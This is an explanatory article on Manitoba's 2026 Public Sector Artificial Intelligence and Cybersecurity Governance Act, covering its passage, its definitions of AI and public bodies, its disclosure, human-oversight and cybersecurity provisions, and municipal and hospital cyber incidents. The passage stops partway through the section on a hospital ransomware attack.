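# Manitoba's Public Sector Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Governance Act

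## What the Act is and how it became law

The Public Sector Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Governance Act is a statute of the Canadian province of Manitoba. It covers how public bodies, such as government departments, health authorities, universities and towns, use artificial intelligence and protect their computer systems and data. Mike Moroz, the province's Minister of Innovation and New Technology, introduced it in March 2026 as Bill 51, and it became law on 1 June. In late November it still bound nobody because the government had not brought it into force, and there was no sign of the detailed rules on which nearly all its duties depend.

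### Manitoba's government and public sector

Canada divides law-making between the federal Parliament in Ottawa and ten provinces. The provinces are responsible for most everyday services, including hospitals, schools and local government. Manitoba is in the middle of the country, between Saskatchewan and Ontario, and its capital is Winnipeg. Its legislature has a single chamber, the Legislative Assembly, whose members are called MLAs. The centre-left New Democratic Party has governed since 2023 under Premier Wab Kinew, and the Progressive Conservatives form the opposition.

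The Lieutenant Governor, currently Anita Neville, represents the King in Manitoba and formally approves its laws. In the province's statutes, "Lieutenant Governor in Council" means in practice the cabinet, which is the provincial ministers acting together. When a statute gives a power to the Lieutenant Governor in Council, the ministers make the decision and the Lieutenant Governor signs it.

Section 1 of the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's bill, *The Public Sector Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Governance Act*, lists the kinds of "public sector entity" that the law can cover: the government, government agencies, other "reporting organizations" under the province's Financial Administration Act, and municipalities, along with some small northern and rural local governments. An explanatory note attached to the bill gives health authorities, universities and school divisions as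 examples. The definition does not cover private companies, even when a public body relies on their software.

The list sets out which bodies the law can cover. Section 3 applies the law only to "prescribed" entities, so a body on the list has no duties until a regulation names it.

### From first reading to royal assent

A bill is a proposed law. The Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's *How Laws Are Made* explains the stages a bill must pass, and the Assembly's *Status of Bills* (2026) gives the date Bill 51 passed each of them.

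Moroz introduced the bill at first reading on 17 March 2026. At this stage, the sponsor moves that the Assembly introduce the bill and may briefly explain its purpose, but there is no debate. The government had already opened a public consultation on AI rules, which *Manitoba launches consultations on AI regulation* (Singh, 2026) reported on 4 March.

Second reading followed on 14 April. At this stage, the most important according to the Assembly's guide, MLAs question the sponsor, debate the bill and vote on its principle. The bill then went to the Standing Committee on Social and Economic Development, a group of MLAs from both sides of the chamber. Any member of the public may speak to the committee or send a written submission, after which the MLAs review the bill clause by clause and can amend it. The environmental group Manitoba Eco-Network dated its submission 22 April (Fast, 2026,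 *Manitoba Eco-Network Comments About Bill 51*), and the committee stage was complete on 23 April, according to the official table.

When a bill comes back from committee, members can again propose changes at report stage. The final vote is on "concurrence and third reading", which Bill 51 passed on 5 May, three weeks after second reading. Each session, the opposition can hold over up to five government bills until the fall, but it did not hold over Bill 51.

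Bill 51 received royal assent, the Lieutenant Governor's formal approval that turns a bill into an Act, on 1 June. It was in a batch of 43 government bills approved on the last night before the summer recess. *Long list of new legislation set to receive royal assent* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in the previous week MLAs sat for 30 hours while the Progressive Conservatives tried to delay the budget bill, and Kinew threatened to call the house back for the summer. Bill 51 had passed its final vote almost four weeks before assent, which came just under eleven weeks after the bill was introduced.

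The legislature passed Bill 51 without amendment. The official table shows "No" for amendments both in committee and at report stage, and the Manitoba Law Library's *Legislative Update* (2026) marks six of the session's government bills "with Amendments", but not Bill 51. The Act's wording should therefore match the version MLAs received on 17 March, apart from any small printing corrections. The section numbers below come from that version.

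The Act has two official references. Lawyers cite it as chapter 43 of the Statutes of Manitoba for 2026 (e.g., Taylor McCaffrey, 2026). Section 11 of the Act also assigns it a permanent chapter number, P261, in the Continuing Consolidation, the province's running collection of its statutes.

### Statutes, regulations and framework laws

A statute is a law that the legislature passes by the route just described. A regulation is a rule that cabinet or a single minister makes, using a power that a statute gives them. People must obey regulations just as they must obey statutes, but a regulation needs no readings or vote in the Assembly, so a government can make or change one far more quickly.

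The law firm Taylor McCaffrey calls the Manitoba Act "largely framework legislation", and MLT Aikins' *Manitoba’s new AI and Cybersecurity Governance Act* uses the similar term "enabling legislation". In a framework law, the legislature names the subjects, says who may make rules about them, and leaves the substance to later regulations. Most modern statutes leave less to regulations, usually fees, forms and lists.

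Bill 49, from the same night, also concerned AI, and Torys' *Manitoba introduces algorithmic pricing and public sector AI regulation* (2026) discusses the two bills together. Bill 49 amended the province's Business Practices Act to prohibit personalized algorithmic pricing, in which software sets a price for the individual customer, unless the consumer consents. That tells a shop owner roughly what to stop doing, whereas Torys could write only that public sector entities "may soon be subject to regulations" under Bill 51.

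The Act's AI duties fit into three short sections, and almost all of them are tied to regulations. Under section 4, a public body must tell the public about its use of an AI system "if required by and in accordance with the regulations". Section 10 lets cabinet make regulations on AI under eleven headings. Another six headings cover cybersecurity, and the minister may separately set technical standards in both fields.

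Suppose a Manitoba town puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about property tax. Before the Act obliges the town to tell residents anything about the chatbot, several things have to happen:

- Cabinet has to bring the Act into force.
- A regulation has to name the town, or a class of towns that includes it, as a body to which section 4 applies.
- A regulation has to require the information, and say what the town must publish and when.

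To hold the chatbot to a technical standard as well, the minister has to make another regulation that sets the standard and names the bodies it covers. The other steps impose no duties without the second, so if cabinet brought the Act into force and did nothing else, no public body in Manitoba would have a duty under it.

### Whether the Act is in force

Royal assent makes a bill law but does not always bring it into effect. Some Acts take effect on the day of assent, others on a date written into them, and others on a date set by proclamation, a formal announcement by the Lieutenant Governor on cabinet's order. Under section 12, this Act takes effect on a date set by proclamation. This is not unusual, as 17 of the 43 government bills that received assent on 1 June depend wholly on proclamation.

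Cabinet has not used this power, as far as the public record shows. The Government of Manitoba's *List of Acts and parts of Acts coming into force by proclamation* (2026), updated to 11 July, has no entry for chapter 43. A summer guide from the law firm Fillmore Riley, *Manitoba's new AI and cybersecurity governance framework for the public sector*, describes the Act as not yet proclaimed and its regulations as not yet written. The Manitoba Law Library's updates, which run to 24 November, include no proclamation concerning the Act.

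It is harder to say how much the delay means. Other laws from the same night have moved faster. Cabinet ordered the proclamation of Bill 49 on 17 June, and the pricing rules took effect on 1 July. An Act establishing Yellowquill University College came into force on 1 October, and changes to the province's adult abuse registry on 1 November. But the government's list also contains the Radiation Protection Act, which dates from 2015 and which cabinet has now set to take effect on 31 January 2027. Six months is a short wait by comparison. If the government means to write the regulations first, it also has little reason to hurry, since proclamation alone would change nothing for any public body.

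The government appears to have made no regulations under the Act, though the available record is incomplete. After the Act received assent, the library listed regulations 45 to 109 and 118 to 121 for 2026, none of which was made under the Act. The eight numbers in between, from the weeks of 9 October to 10 November, are missing from the updates. One of them could concern AI or cybersecurity in the public sector, but it would be surprising for the government to issue the first rules under a new law so quietly, and a regulation under an Act that is not in force would ordinarily have no effect yet.

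No draft regulation has been found either. The Act requires the minister to consult the public before making a regulation, except in urgent cases, and the last known step is two public sessions in August. *Province to hold public consultation in Brandon on digital security, AI* (Sanders, 2026) gave the dates as 10 August in Brandon, in western Manitoba, and 12 August in Winnipeg. *Private governance or public good* (Nutbean, 2026), an opinion article by someone who attended the Brandon session, describes the purpose as discussing regulations for Bill 51.

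The wait also delays the Act's review of its regulations. Section 10 requires the minister to have a report prepared on the effectiveness of each regulation within three years after the regulation comes into force, and then to put the report before the Assembly. No regulation is in force yet, so the three years have not started.

Ontario, like Manitoba, has an AI law without AI rules. It passed a similar Act in 2024, and its government filed two regulations under that Act in March 2026. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that neither regulation dealt with artificial intelligence.

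### What the Act covers, and who disagrees about it

The Act lets cabinet require public bodies to tell people about the AI systems they use, keep a written framework setting out who is accountable for each system and how they test it, manage the risks, and have a person supervise the system in specified circumstances. Cabinet can also forbid particular uses of AI. It can require cybersecurity programs and incident reports, and the minister can, with cabinet's approval, issue a binding cybersecurity order to a single public body. The preamble's general reasons for the Act are that AI may change society for the better, but people may misuse it or its effects may fall unequally, and that public bodies already use it to deliver services and make administrative decisions.

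The debate over the Act is mainly about how much detail the legislature should have put in it and what should come next. Few people say Manitoba should have no such law. The government argues for acting early. Moroz, a former teacher, told the Brandon session that governments had let cellphones into daily life and were only now regulating them, and that they must not repeat this pattern with AI (Lambert, 2026, *AI fears voiced during public consultation in Brandon*).

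Municipalities, school divisions and the other bodies that the Act can apply to will have to carry out whatever the regulations require with the staff and budgets they have. They cannot yet know what those requirements will be.

Some critics want the law to do more. Manitoba Eco-Network and others put their objections to the committee in April, when MLAs could still amend the bill. Others came to the subject later, with different concerns. Nutbean went to a session in Brandon ready to complain about data centres and the terms that technology companies impose on their users, and was disappointed that it would not directly address misinformation or the wider harms of AI. Even so, the discussion kept returning to how much government services already depend on private companies to run their digital operations.

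## What the Act requires of public bodies that use AI

Sections 1 to 3 of the Act determine which AI systems and public bodies it can cover. Sections 4 to 6 contain the duties, and section 10(1) lists what cabinet may add to them by regulation.

### Which systems count as AI

Section 1 of the bill defines an "artificial intelligence system" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions", that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The definition also includes any other system that a regulation names.

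Apart from that last addition, the wording almost exactly matches the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that includes Canada. OECD's *What is AI?* shows how the member countries revised that definition in 2023. They removed a condition that people must have defined the system's objectives, and they added "content" to the outputs, which makes clear that the definition covers software that writes text or makes pictures.

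Manitoba left out one sentence of the OECD's definition: AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Autonomy is how far a system can act without people, and adaptiveness is whether it keeps changing once it is in use. The omission probably makes no difference to what the Act covers, because the sentence describes AI systems without adding a test for being one. Software that never changes after a school installs it can be an AI system under both definitions.

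Whether a system counts as AI depends much more on the word "infers". The OECD applies the word both to software that learns from data, such as a language model trained on large amounts of text, and to "knowledge-based" software, which reasons from facts and rules that people write down. A system can therefore count as AI without having learned anything from data. One of the OECD's examples of knowledge-based software is the chess computer Deep Blue. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, and it found good moves by working through what might happen next.

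This makes it hard to tell how simple a program can be and still count as AI. A web page that multiplies the value of a house by the tax rate is following a formula, and few people would call that inference. A program that applies two hundred rules to an application for income support and recommends whether to approve it looks more like a knowledge-based system. The OECD acknowledges that there is no clear line between AI and other software, and suggests that anyone applying its definition may need further criteria to narrow it.

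Manitoba's definition has no such criteria, so it applies regardless of how capable a system is, how many people it affects or how seriously. It clearly includes chatbots, translation tools and software that ranks job applicants, and it very likely includes spam filters and the suggested replies in an email program. A town that has never decided to adopt AI may well have several such systems already. MLT Aikins advises public bodies that are listing their AI systems to include features built into their existing software.

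According to the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's transcript of second reading, Josh Guenter, of the opposition Progressive Conservatives, asked which everyday software the government expected the definition to capture. Moroz replied that the definition was deliberately broad because the technology was moving so quickly. Guenter's colleague Rick Wowchuk then asked whether the government had assessed the risk of catching routine administrative tools. Moroz answered that the government could move the "guardrails" if it had put them in the wrong place, but he did not say whether the definition covered any particular program.

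The Act lets a regulation add a system to the definition but not remove one, so if the government wants to exempt spam filters, it will have to limit the duties instead. A regulation can require disclosure only for certain uses, such as those that help staff make decisions about individual people. Moroz hinted at this in his speech that day when he spoke of risk and bias assessments for "high-impact" uses, a term that does not appear in the Act.

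### Which public bodies the Act can cover

Government departments and municipalities are easy to identify, but "government agencies" and "other reporting organizations" are harder because the Act takes both terms from the province's law on public money, the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's *Financial Administration Act* (1996).

Under that law as it stood in April 2023, a government agency is a board, commission or similar body whose governing members are all appointed by cabinet or by statute. A body whose staff elect even one board member is therefore not a government agency, though it may still be a reporting organization.

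The Act has no separate category for Crown corporations, which are companies the province owns. A Crown corporation such as Manitoba Hydro, the electricity utility, qualifies as a government agency if cabinet appoints its whole board. Moroz told the Assembly that he would work closely with Crown corporations on the regulations, so he evidently expects to include them.

A reporting organization is either a government agency or any other organization that a regulation names as one. The current list is in the Government of Manitoba's *Reporting Organizations Regulation* (2009), last amended in November 2024. It contains:

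- every school division and school district
- every health authority, and every authority that oversees child and family services
- 41 named health care organizations, most of them care homes and community clinics
- Brandon University, the University of Manitoba, the University of Winnipeg, the Université de Saint-Boniface and the University College of the North
- five other bodies, among them Sport Manitoba and Economic Development Winnipeg.

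School divisions, health authorities and these universities can therefore come under the Act, although its text never mentions them. The Act can also cover some organizations that most people would not consider part of government, such as care homes with Mennonite or Baptist roots. A few organizations are listed for only part of what they do. The Fred Douglas Society, for example, is listed only as the operator of its personal care home, so the Act could not cover its use of AI for anything else.

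The list exists to settle which organizations the province treats as part of government for financial reporting. Treasury Board, a committee made up mostly of ministers, can add an organization with cabinet's approval. Adding an organization for accounting reasons would also make it eligible for regulation under the AI law.

The Act does not cover an organization just because it receives public money. A charity with a government grant is outside the Act if it is not on the list and chooses its own board. Federal departments are also outside the Act. Red River College Polytechnic, a public college in Winnipeg, is not on the list, so whether the Act can cover it depends on who appoints its board.

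All of this only makes a body eligible for designation. According to Taylor McCaffrey's *Manitoba’s Public Sector Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Governance Act* (2026), a provision applies to an organization only once a regulation designates the organization, or its class, for that provision. A health authority could therefore have to tell the public about its AI systems without having to meet any technical standard for them.

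### Public chatbots as well as purchased systems

Section 2 states the Act's purpose, which is to set up rules for using AI transparently and accountably, along with standards for cybersecurity. Section 3(2) then sets out which of a public body's AI systems the Act applies to. The body must use the system, and one of the following must also be true:

- The system is "publicly available".
- The body developed or procured it.
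- A third party developed it on the body's behalf.

"Publicly available" could mean a system that anyone can use, such as ChatGPT, or one that the public body itself offers to the public, such as a chatbot on its website. The French text from the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba has equal legal force, but it does not clarify which is meant. It uses the phrase "mis à la disposition du public", or "made available to the public", without specifying who makes the system available.

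The committee that examined Bill 51 did not settle this either. Its transcript, the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's *Standing Committee on Social and Economic Development* (2026), shows that members passed the clauses in blocks without asking about any of them.

The broader reading is more convincing. If "publicly available" meant only systems that a public body offers to the public, the phrase would add almost nothing, because the body has normally built, bought or commissioned those systems and the other two conditions already cover them. Courts usually assume that a legislature had some reason for including a phrase. The broader reading gives this one a clear purpose, which is to let the Act also apply when staff open a free chatbot in a browser that their employer did not buy or build.

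The public body itself must still be the one using the system. When a clerk drafts official letters with a chatbot during working hours, it is natural to say that the town is using it, because a town can act only through its people. It is less clear whether the town is using it if the clerk does this on a personal phone against the town's instructions. The Act does not cover this case, and a regulation probably should.

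The Act may cover systems that one public body lends to another, though the English wording leaves this unclear. Suppose the province builds a translation tool for its own staff and lets a small town use it for free. The tool is not open to everyone, the town did not build it, and "procured" usually suggests a purchase. But the French version uses "obtenus", which means "obtained", and a court could rely on that to read "procured" more broadly.

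If a consultant uses a chatbot to help write a report for the town, the consultant is the user of the AI. The Act does not directly regulate private firms, but section 10(1) lets cabinet make rules for public bodies' procurement and contracts for services relating to the use of AI. Taylor McCaffrey expects that such rules could affect how public bodies choose suppliers, what rights they have to audit them, how they control subcontracting and when they can end a contract. These rules would bind the town, which would then have to put the terms into its contract with the supplier.

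The rest of section 3 concerns conflicts with other laws and the effect of breaking this one.

### Telling the public

Section 4 first requires public bodies to give the public information about the use of an AI system. The section does not specify what information, but a regulation under section 10(1)(b) may set out what a body must disclose, to whom, and when and how it must publish and update the information. The regulation may also require clear and understandable language.

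These choices could produce very different rules. A regulation might require each health authority to post a list of its AI systems once a year, or to notify every patient whose X-ray an AI system has examined. The list would help a journalist or a researcher, but a patient would probably never see it. At second reading, Moroz promised "clear public disclosure of where AI has been used", which could describe either rule.

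The same paragraph of the Act lets cabinet make regulations that name information bodies need not disclose, or that exempt bodies from the duty to disclose in specified circumstances. One ordinary reason for such a power is that a tax office would not want to publish exactly what its software treats as signs of fraud, since people could then avoid detection. But the Act does not limit exemptions to cases like that, and it does not require a body that relies on one to say so.

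Cabinet can also apply different rules to different classes of bodies. Lauren Stone, speaking for the Progressive Conservatives in committee, said transparency requirements must be clearly defined and consistent across the public sector, but the Act does not guarantee either.

### Accountability frameworks and risk management

Section 4 also requires a public body to develop and implement an "accountability framework", a written arrangement for who answers for an AI system and how they check it. Regulations may set the framework's form and contents, when the body must update it, and what named people in the organization are responsible for. Regulations may also require records covering the different phases of a system's use, its performance and how staff monitor it.

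A regulation on frameworks "may include" two of the best-known safeguards for AI. One is testing for bias, which means checking whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Suppose a school division uses software to predict which students are likely to drop out. Testers could look back at students who graduated and count how many the software had wrongly flagged. If it flagged 20 out of 200 in one group and 50 out of 200 in another, the false alarm rates are 10% and 25%. The division could then try to reduce the gap, for example by retraining the software or changing the score at which it flags a student, or it could stop using the software.

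The Act leaves all the difficult parts of such a test to the regulation: which groups to compare, which kind of error to count, and how large a gap is acceptable. In the example, testers could also have counted the students who dropped out but whom the software missed, which might have shown a different pattern.

The other safeguard is an impact and risk assessment, a structured study of whom a system may affect and how badly. A regulation may require public bodies to develop and use tools for this assessment, and measures to reduce any risks they find. The Act does not specify whether a body must finish the assessment before it starts using the system. The timing matters because a system is much easier to drop before staff depend on it.

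The Act does not guarantee "impact and risk assessments and human oversight". Its preamble says that governing AI requires frameworks that provide for them, but a preamble creates no duties. Cabinet could lawfully make a regulation on accountability frameworks that left out both bias testing and impact assessments. The duty to have a framework also does not include a duty to publish it. Residents would see it only if the rules on public information, or some other law, gave them access.

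Section 4 also requires bodies to take steps to manage the risks of using AI. The regulation may specify the steps, including monitoring, reporting and recordkeeping. These steps overlap with the framework, but the power to specify them is separate, so cabinet could require a small municipality to keep a simple log of problems with its chatbot without making it write a full framework.

### Permitted and prohibited uses

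Besides requiring disclosure and paperwork, section 4 restricts how a named body may use AI. The body must use an AI system in accordance with the regulations, and must not use it for anything the regulations prohibit.

Cabinet can set conditions on an AI system, restrict it to specified purposes, or prohibit a use altogether. For instance, it could let hospitals use an AI tool to summarize meetings but not patients' records. Moroz told the Assembly that limits or prohibitions would be possible where an application's risks outweigh its benefits.

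The Act's only example of a purpose that cabinet might prohibit is, surprisingly, "the production of artistic or creative material". It does not mention identifying people by their faces or refusing somebody a benefit without any human involvement. Moroz did not explain the example in his second reading speech. It may be meant to protect the work of illustrators, writers and designers whom public bodies would otherwise hire, but this is a guess.

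A ban in those words would also be hard to apply. A library mural is clearly artistic and a bus timetable is not, but a tourism slogan or the opening of a mayor's speech would be harder to classify. The category seems even broader in the French version, which uses "originale" where the English has "creative", since writing can be original without being creative. Any regulation that used this example would need its own definition of the category.

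### Human oversight

Section 5 applies when a named body uses an AI system in circumstances that a regulation sets out. The body must ensure that an individual oversees the use of the system and provides additional information about it, in both cases as the regulations require.

The word "individual" means a body cannot meet this duty by using a second piece of software to check the first. Section 10(1)(h) lets cabinet regulate oversight "including by an individual", so a regulation could add other kinds of checking, such as review by a committee, but a person is still required wherever section 5 applies.

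The Act leaves open what that person must do. In a welfare office, oversight could mean that a caseworker reads every recommendation from the software and makes the decision personally, that a supervisor watches the system at work and can stop it, or that somebody reviews a sample of last month's decisions. These arrangements differ greatly in cost and in what they can prevent. By reviewing a monthly sample, the office might discover that it wrongly refused people support, but only after they had gone without it. The Act does not require the person to have training, enough time, or the authority to overrule the system, though a regulation could require all three.

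The duty to provide additional information is equally undefined. The Act does not specify who receives it. The one example in section 10(1) is information on how to ask a public body about its use of AI. This would give people somebody to contact, but not a right to an explanation of why a system scored them as it did. Cabinet could require more by regulation, but section 5 does not oblige it to.

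### Technical standards and the steps before a duty binds

Under section 6, a named body must comply with the technical standards "for that use" of an AI system, so a standard can depend on how a product is used as well as on the product itself. For example, the standards could require a strict accuracy test for a language model used to answer questions about medication, but no accuracy test when the same model is used to edit meeting minutes. The minister sets these standards and may adopt one written by another government or a non-governmental organization.

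Once the Act is in force, each duty has its own route into effect:

| Duty | Who names the bodies | What else a regulation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Public information, accountability framework, risk management (section 4) | Cabinet | Require the particular step |
| Conditions and bans on use (section 4) | Cabinet | Set the condition or the ban |
| Human oversight and additional information (section 5) | Cabinet, separately from section 4 | Set out the circumstances and what the person must do |
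| Technical standards (section 6) | The minister | Set a standard for that use |

Cabinet may also make regulations on any other matter relating to public bodies' use of AI if it considers this necessary or advisable for the Act's purpose. It would probably need this power to add a system to the definition of AI, since nothing else in section 10(1) mentions doing so.

### A town with a chatbot and a clerk

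The town from the previous section, whose website chatbot answers questions about property tax, shows how these conditions work together. Suppose the town bought the chatbot from a software company, and one of its clerks drafts letters to residents with a free AI tool that anybody can use. Neither would be unusual, since the Association of Manitoba Municipalities (2026), which represents the province's local governments, told the committee in April that some of them had begun to use AI tools.

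The town is a municipality, so the Act can cover it. The clerk's tool is an AI system because it infers from a request how to write a letter. The chatbot is also an AI system if it composes its own answers, but probably not if it only shows a fixed paragraph when a resident clicks on "due dates". Section 3(2) includes the chatbot because the town procured it, and the clerk's tool because it is publicly available.

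For now, the Act imposes no duty on the town for either of them. But Fillmore Riley notes that privacy law already governs how public bodies collect, use and disclose personal information, whether or not AI is involved. The clerk should consider that law before pasting a resident's tax file into a free chatbot.

Suppose cabinet brings the Act into force and makes a regulation applying section 4 to municipalities with more than 5,000 people. A town with 8,000 residents would then have to meet whatever requirements the regulation sets for the bodies it names, while nothing would change for a town with 3,000.

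If the regulation required named bodies to publish a list of the AI systems that communicate directly with the public, but exempted tools that staff use for drafting, a named town would have to list its public chatbot but not the tool its clerk uses to draft letters. If the regulation instead required a notice on every document that AI had helped to write, each letter the clerk drafted with the tool would need one.

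A requirement for impact assessments could be harder to apply. If the town's chatbot gives a resident the wrong due date, the resident may pay late and owe a penalty. But if the requirement covered only systems that affect decisions about individuals, the town might argue that its chatbot is exempt because it decides nothing. Whether the town has to assess the risk in advance would depend on how cabinet had worded the rule.

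Limits on use would affect the clerk more. A regulation might bar staff from entering personal information into publicly available AI tools. The clerk could still ask a tool to draft a letter about overdue taxes, but would have to add the name, address and amount afterwards. If cabinet also banned the use of AI for artistic or creative material, the clerk could not use the tool to make a poster for the summer fair.

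None of this would require the town to have a person oversee its AI systems. Suppose cabinet also names the town for section 5 and specifies that the section applies whenever an AI system sends a message to a member of the public before an employee has read it. The town would then have to assign someone to oversee the chatbot, and the regulation might require that person to read a sample of conversations every week and correct wrong answers. The clerk's letters would not be covered, as long as the clerk reads each one before sending it.

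A technical standard from the minister might require a public chatbot to answer a fixed set of test questions correctly before a municipality puts it online. The municipality would probably have to ask the software company to run the test. If the contract did not require the company to help, the municipality would have to renegotiate it or take the chatbot down.

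## What the Act requires on cybersecurity

The Act's cybersecurity duties, in sections 7 to 9, can apply to public bodies whether or not they use AI, while its AI duties apply only to those that do. Fillmore Riley describes the cybersecurity duties as a separate track. For example, cabinet could require a town that doesn't use AI to protect the tax roll, payroll and email it keeps on computers. As with the AI duties, a public body has no cybersecurity duties under the Act until a regulation names it.

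### What counts as cybersecurity

Section 1 of the bill defines cybersecurity as the "security, continuity, confidentiality, integrity and availability" of digital information and of the infrastructure that stores and transmits it. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read a record, integrity means that nobody has wrongly changed it, and availability means that staff can access it when they need it. The definition also includes the technologies and practices that protect networks, computers, programs and information from attack, damage or unauthorized access.

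The Act's definition of cybersecurity covers accidents as well as attacks. If a burst pipe floods a school division's server room and teachers lose access to attendance records for a week, the division has a cybersecurity problem under this definition. Cabinet could therefore require backups as well as defences against intruders.

### Security programs, incident reports and standards

Under section 7, a named body must comply with whatever cybersecurity requirements the regulations set. Section 10(2) suggests what these might be. The main one is a cybersecurity program, and a regulation may require the program to include:

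- the roles and responsibilities of particular people
- reports on the body's progress
- education for staff
- plans for responding to an incident and recovering from it
- oversight of how the body carries out the program.

Cabinet can require all or only some of these elements. For example, it could require a full program from a health authority but only a list of emergency phone numbers from a village.

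A regulation can also require public bodies to report incidents to the minister, or to another person it specifies, and can set different rules for different types of incident. For example, a hospital might have to report ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment) within a few hours, but report a count of fraudulent emails only once a year. The Association of Manitoba Municipalities wrote that officials told it at a 2 April briefing that the bill was meant to support more consistent reporting. With consistent reports, the province could notice that five towns had received the same fake invoice and warn the others. But the Act does not require the minister to do anything with the reports.

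Section 10(2) also does not mention telling the public. At second reading, according to the Legislative Assembly of Manitoba's transcript, Guenter asked whether the government would disclose significant breaches or keep the reports internal. Moroz said he intended to be as transparent as the public demanded, and expected public bodies to immediately tell the people directly affected. He would not commit to a deadline before the consultations. Cabinet could probably require public notice under its general power to regulate other cybersecurity matters.

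Section 8 adds technical standards, which the minister sets without cabinet. The Act does not explain how a standard differs from a requirement, but standards are usually more detailed. A requirement might be to keep backups, while a standard might call for a daily copy on a machine disconnected from the network, so that ransomware cannot reach it.

The minister can also adopt a standard written by an outside organization, including any later changes to it. This would save a lot of work and keep the rules up to date, but the organization could then change the duties of Manitoba's towns without a new regulation or the public consultation that one normally requires.

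### Orders to a single public body

Section 9 lets the minister issue a "directive", a binding cybersecurity order to one public body. Suppose attackers keep getting into staff email at a university that asks only for a password. The minister could draft a directive requiring the university to ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, by a certain date. Cabinet would have to approve the directive before it was issued. The university would then have to comply, and the minister would have to make the directive public. It would not apply to other universities with the same weakness.

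The minister can issue a directive only to a prescribed body, so a regulation has to name the university first. It is less clear whether cabinet must also make cybersecurity rules first. Section 9 describes a directive as "respecting" the requirements and standards under sections 7 and 8, which suggests that some already exist. However, a directive may also "establish different requirements or standards", so the minister could use one to give a village with two employees easier requirements than the general rules.

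The duties to consult the public and to arrange a review within three years apply to regulations but not to directives. This makes a directive quicker to issue than a regulation, but the minister still needs cabinet's approval, so it is poorly suited to the first hours of an attack. It seems more useful when a body has known about a weakness for months and has not fixed it.

The Act gives the minister no such power over AI. If one hospital's software gave bad advice about which patients to treat first, the minister could not issue a directive to turn it off. Cabinet could achieve much the same result with a regulation for that hospital alone, since section 10(4) allows regulations to be "particular" in their application, but the minister would have to consult the public first unless the matter was urgent. A cybersecurity directive might still cover an AI system with a security flaw, such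 as a chatbot that shows residents each other's tax records. Moroz did not explain in his second reading speech why the power covers only cybersecurity.

Making a directive public could be risky. An order to start asking for a second proof of identity would reveal that the university does not ask for one yet. Auditor General Manitoba, the independent office that audits the provincial government, faced a similar problem in 2022, when it found that the province was not adequately controlling "privileged access", meaning accounts with unusually wide powers over a computer system. It published that conclusion but put the more detailed findings in internal letters because attackers could misuse the details to break into the systems, according to the audit report as quoted in Global News' *Manitoba not doing enough to protect information systems*.

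Section 9 does not clearly allow the minister to hold back details in this way. The minister must make "the directive" publicly available in any manner the minister considers appropriate. That wording allows a choice between, say, a website and an official gazette, but it is hard to read it as permission to redact parts of the text. Section 9 sets no deadline, however, so the minister could delay publication until the university had fixed the weakness. Alternatively, the directive could require the university to meet a published standard by a certain date, while officials discussed the particular weakness in private.

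There is still a good case for publishing directives. Many of the bodies that could receive one have elected councils or boards, and voters should be able to find out when the province has overruled the people they elected. Wowchuk asked at second reading whether directives would be public and would include a justification. The bill already required publication, and Moroz said he expected a transparent process, but the Act does not require the minister to give reasons.

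### The theft from Westlake-Gladstone

In the best-documented attack on a Manitoba municipality, someone used a credit union's online banking service to make 48 withdrawals from an account of the Municipality of Westlake-Gladstone, a rural area west of Winnipeg. The withdrawals, made between 19 December 2019 and 5 January 2020, were each just under $10,000 and totalled $472,377.15. The municipality noticed in January and told the credit union and the police, who did not find the money or the thief.

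These details come from Auditor General Manitoba's *Investigation Report* (August 2025), which the office produced after the finance minister asked it to examine several municipalities. Between January 2023 and February 2024, the auditors interviewed staff, reviewed records and documented how the municipalities and the provincial department responsible for them worked. They found that Westlake-Gladstone had never investigated how the thief got into the account. By the time anyone asked, it may have been too late to find out, because organizations often keep access logs for only a limited period.

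The auditors recommended that every municipality adopt at least the baseline controls of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a federal agency. The centre designed them for small and medium-sized organizations that cannot afford the larger international frameworks. They include a written plan for responding to incidents, a second proof of identity for important accounts such as bank accounts, and security training for all employees. The auditors thought these controls could have helped Westlake-Gladstone detect the theft promptly and possibly prevent it. It is impossible to be more definite without knowing how the theft happened. A code from a phone would probably stop a thief who had only stolen a password, but might not stop one who had tricked an employee into reading out the code.

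The report is much weaker evidence about municipalities in general, because the auditors did not examine cybersecurity controls anywhere else. They looked at six other municipalities, but only because of allegations about matters such as fire trucks bought without a tender and ineligible expenses.

They also recommended that the Department of Municipal and Northern Relations monitor whether municipalities adopt the controls. The department accepted this but pointed out that Manitoba's laws respect municipal autonomy and do not dictate how municipalities run their internal operations. It offered to write guidance with municipal associations and to survey municipalities about their current practices.

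The Act would let the minister adopt the federal baseline controls as a technical standard under section 8 and require every municipality to meet it. This would make the auditors' recommendation a legal duty. Incident reports could also be required to explain how the attacker got in, which might have prompted Westlake-Gladstone to investigate while the evidence was fresh.

However, public bodies do not always submit the reports that the law requires. The auditors found that 33 of 137 municipalities (24%) had failed to submit at least one year of required audited financial statements. The law allows a $5,000 fine for this, but the department had never imposed one. It withheld federal grant payments instead, and the municipalities that the auditors asked about this said they could manage without the money.

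A few months later, the province still knew little about municipal cybersecurity. *The Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (Legislative Assembly of Manitoba, 2025) records a hearing on 17 November 2025 at which Maurice Bouvier, the department's deputy minister, said the survey was still in preparation. Wayne Ewasko, a Progressive Conservative MLA, asked what percentage of municipalities were already working on cybersecurity. Bouvier could say only that they were at different stages of readiness. He expected large differences between them and said that even simple habits, such as sharing passwords in an office, matter.

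### Attacks on a hospital and a disability service

On 10 August 2026, the day of the Act's consultation session in Brandon, Shared Health announced a ransomware attack at Manitoba's largest hospital, the Health Sciences Centre in Winnipeg. Shared Health manages health care across the province. The Canadian Press reported that the attack affected door access, heating, ventilation and cooling. Shared Health said that patient care continued and that it had no indication that patients were affected. The nurses' union, which the year before had declared the hospital too dangerous to work at, worried that somebody might be able to unlock the doors. Its president had heard that security guards were standing at the entrances.

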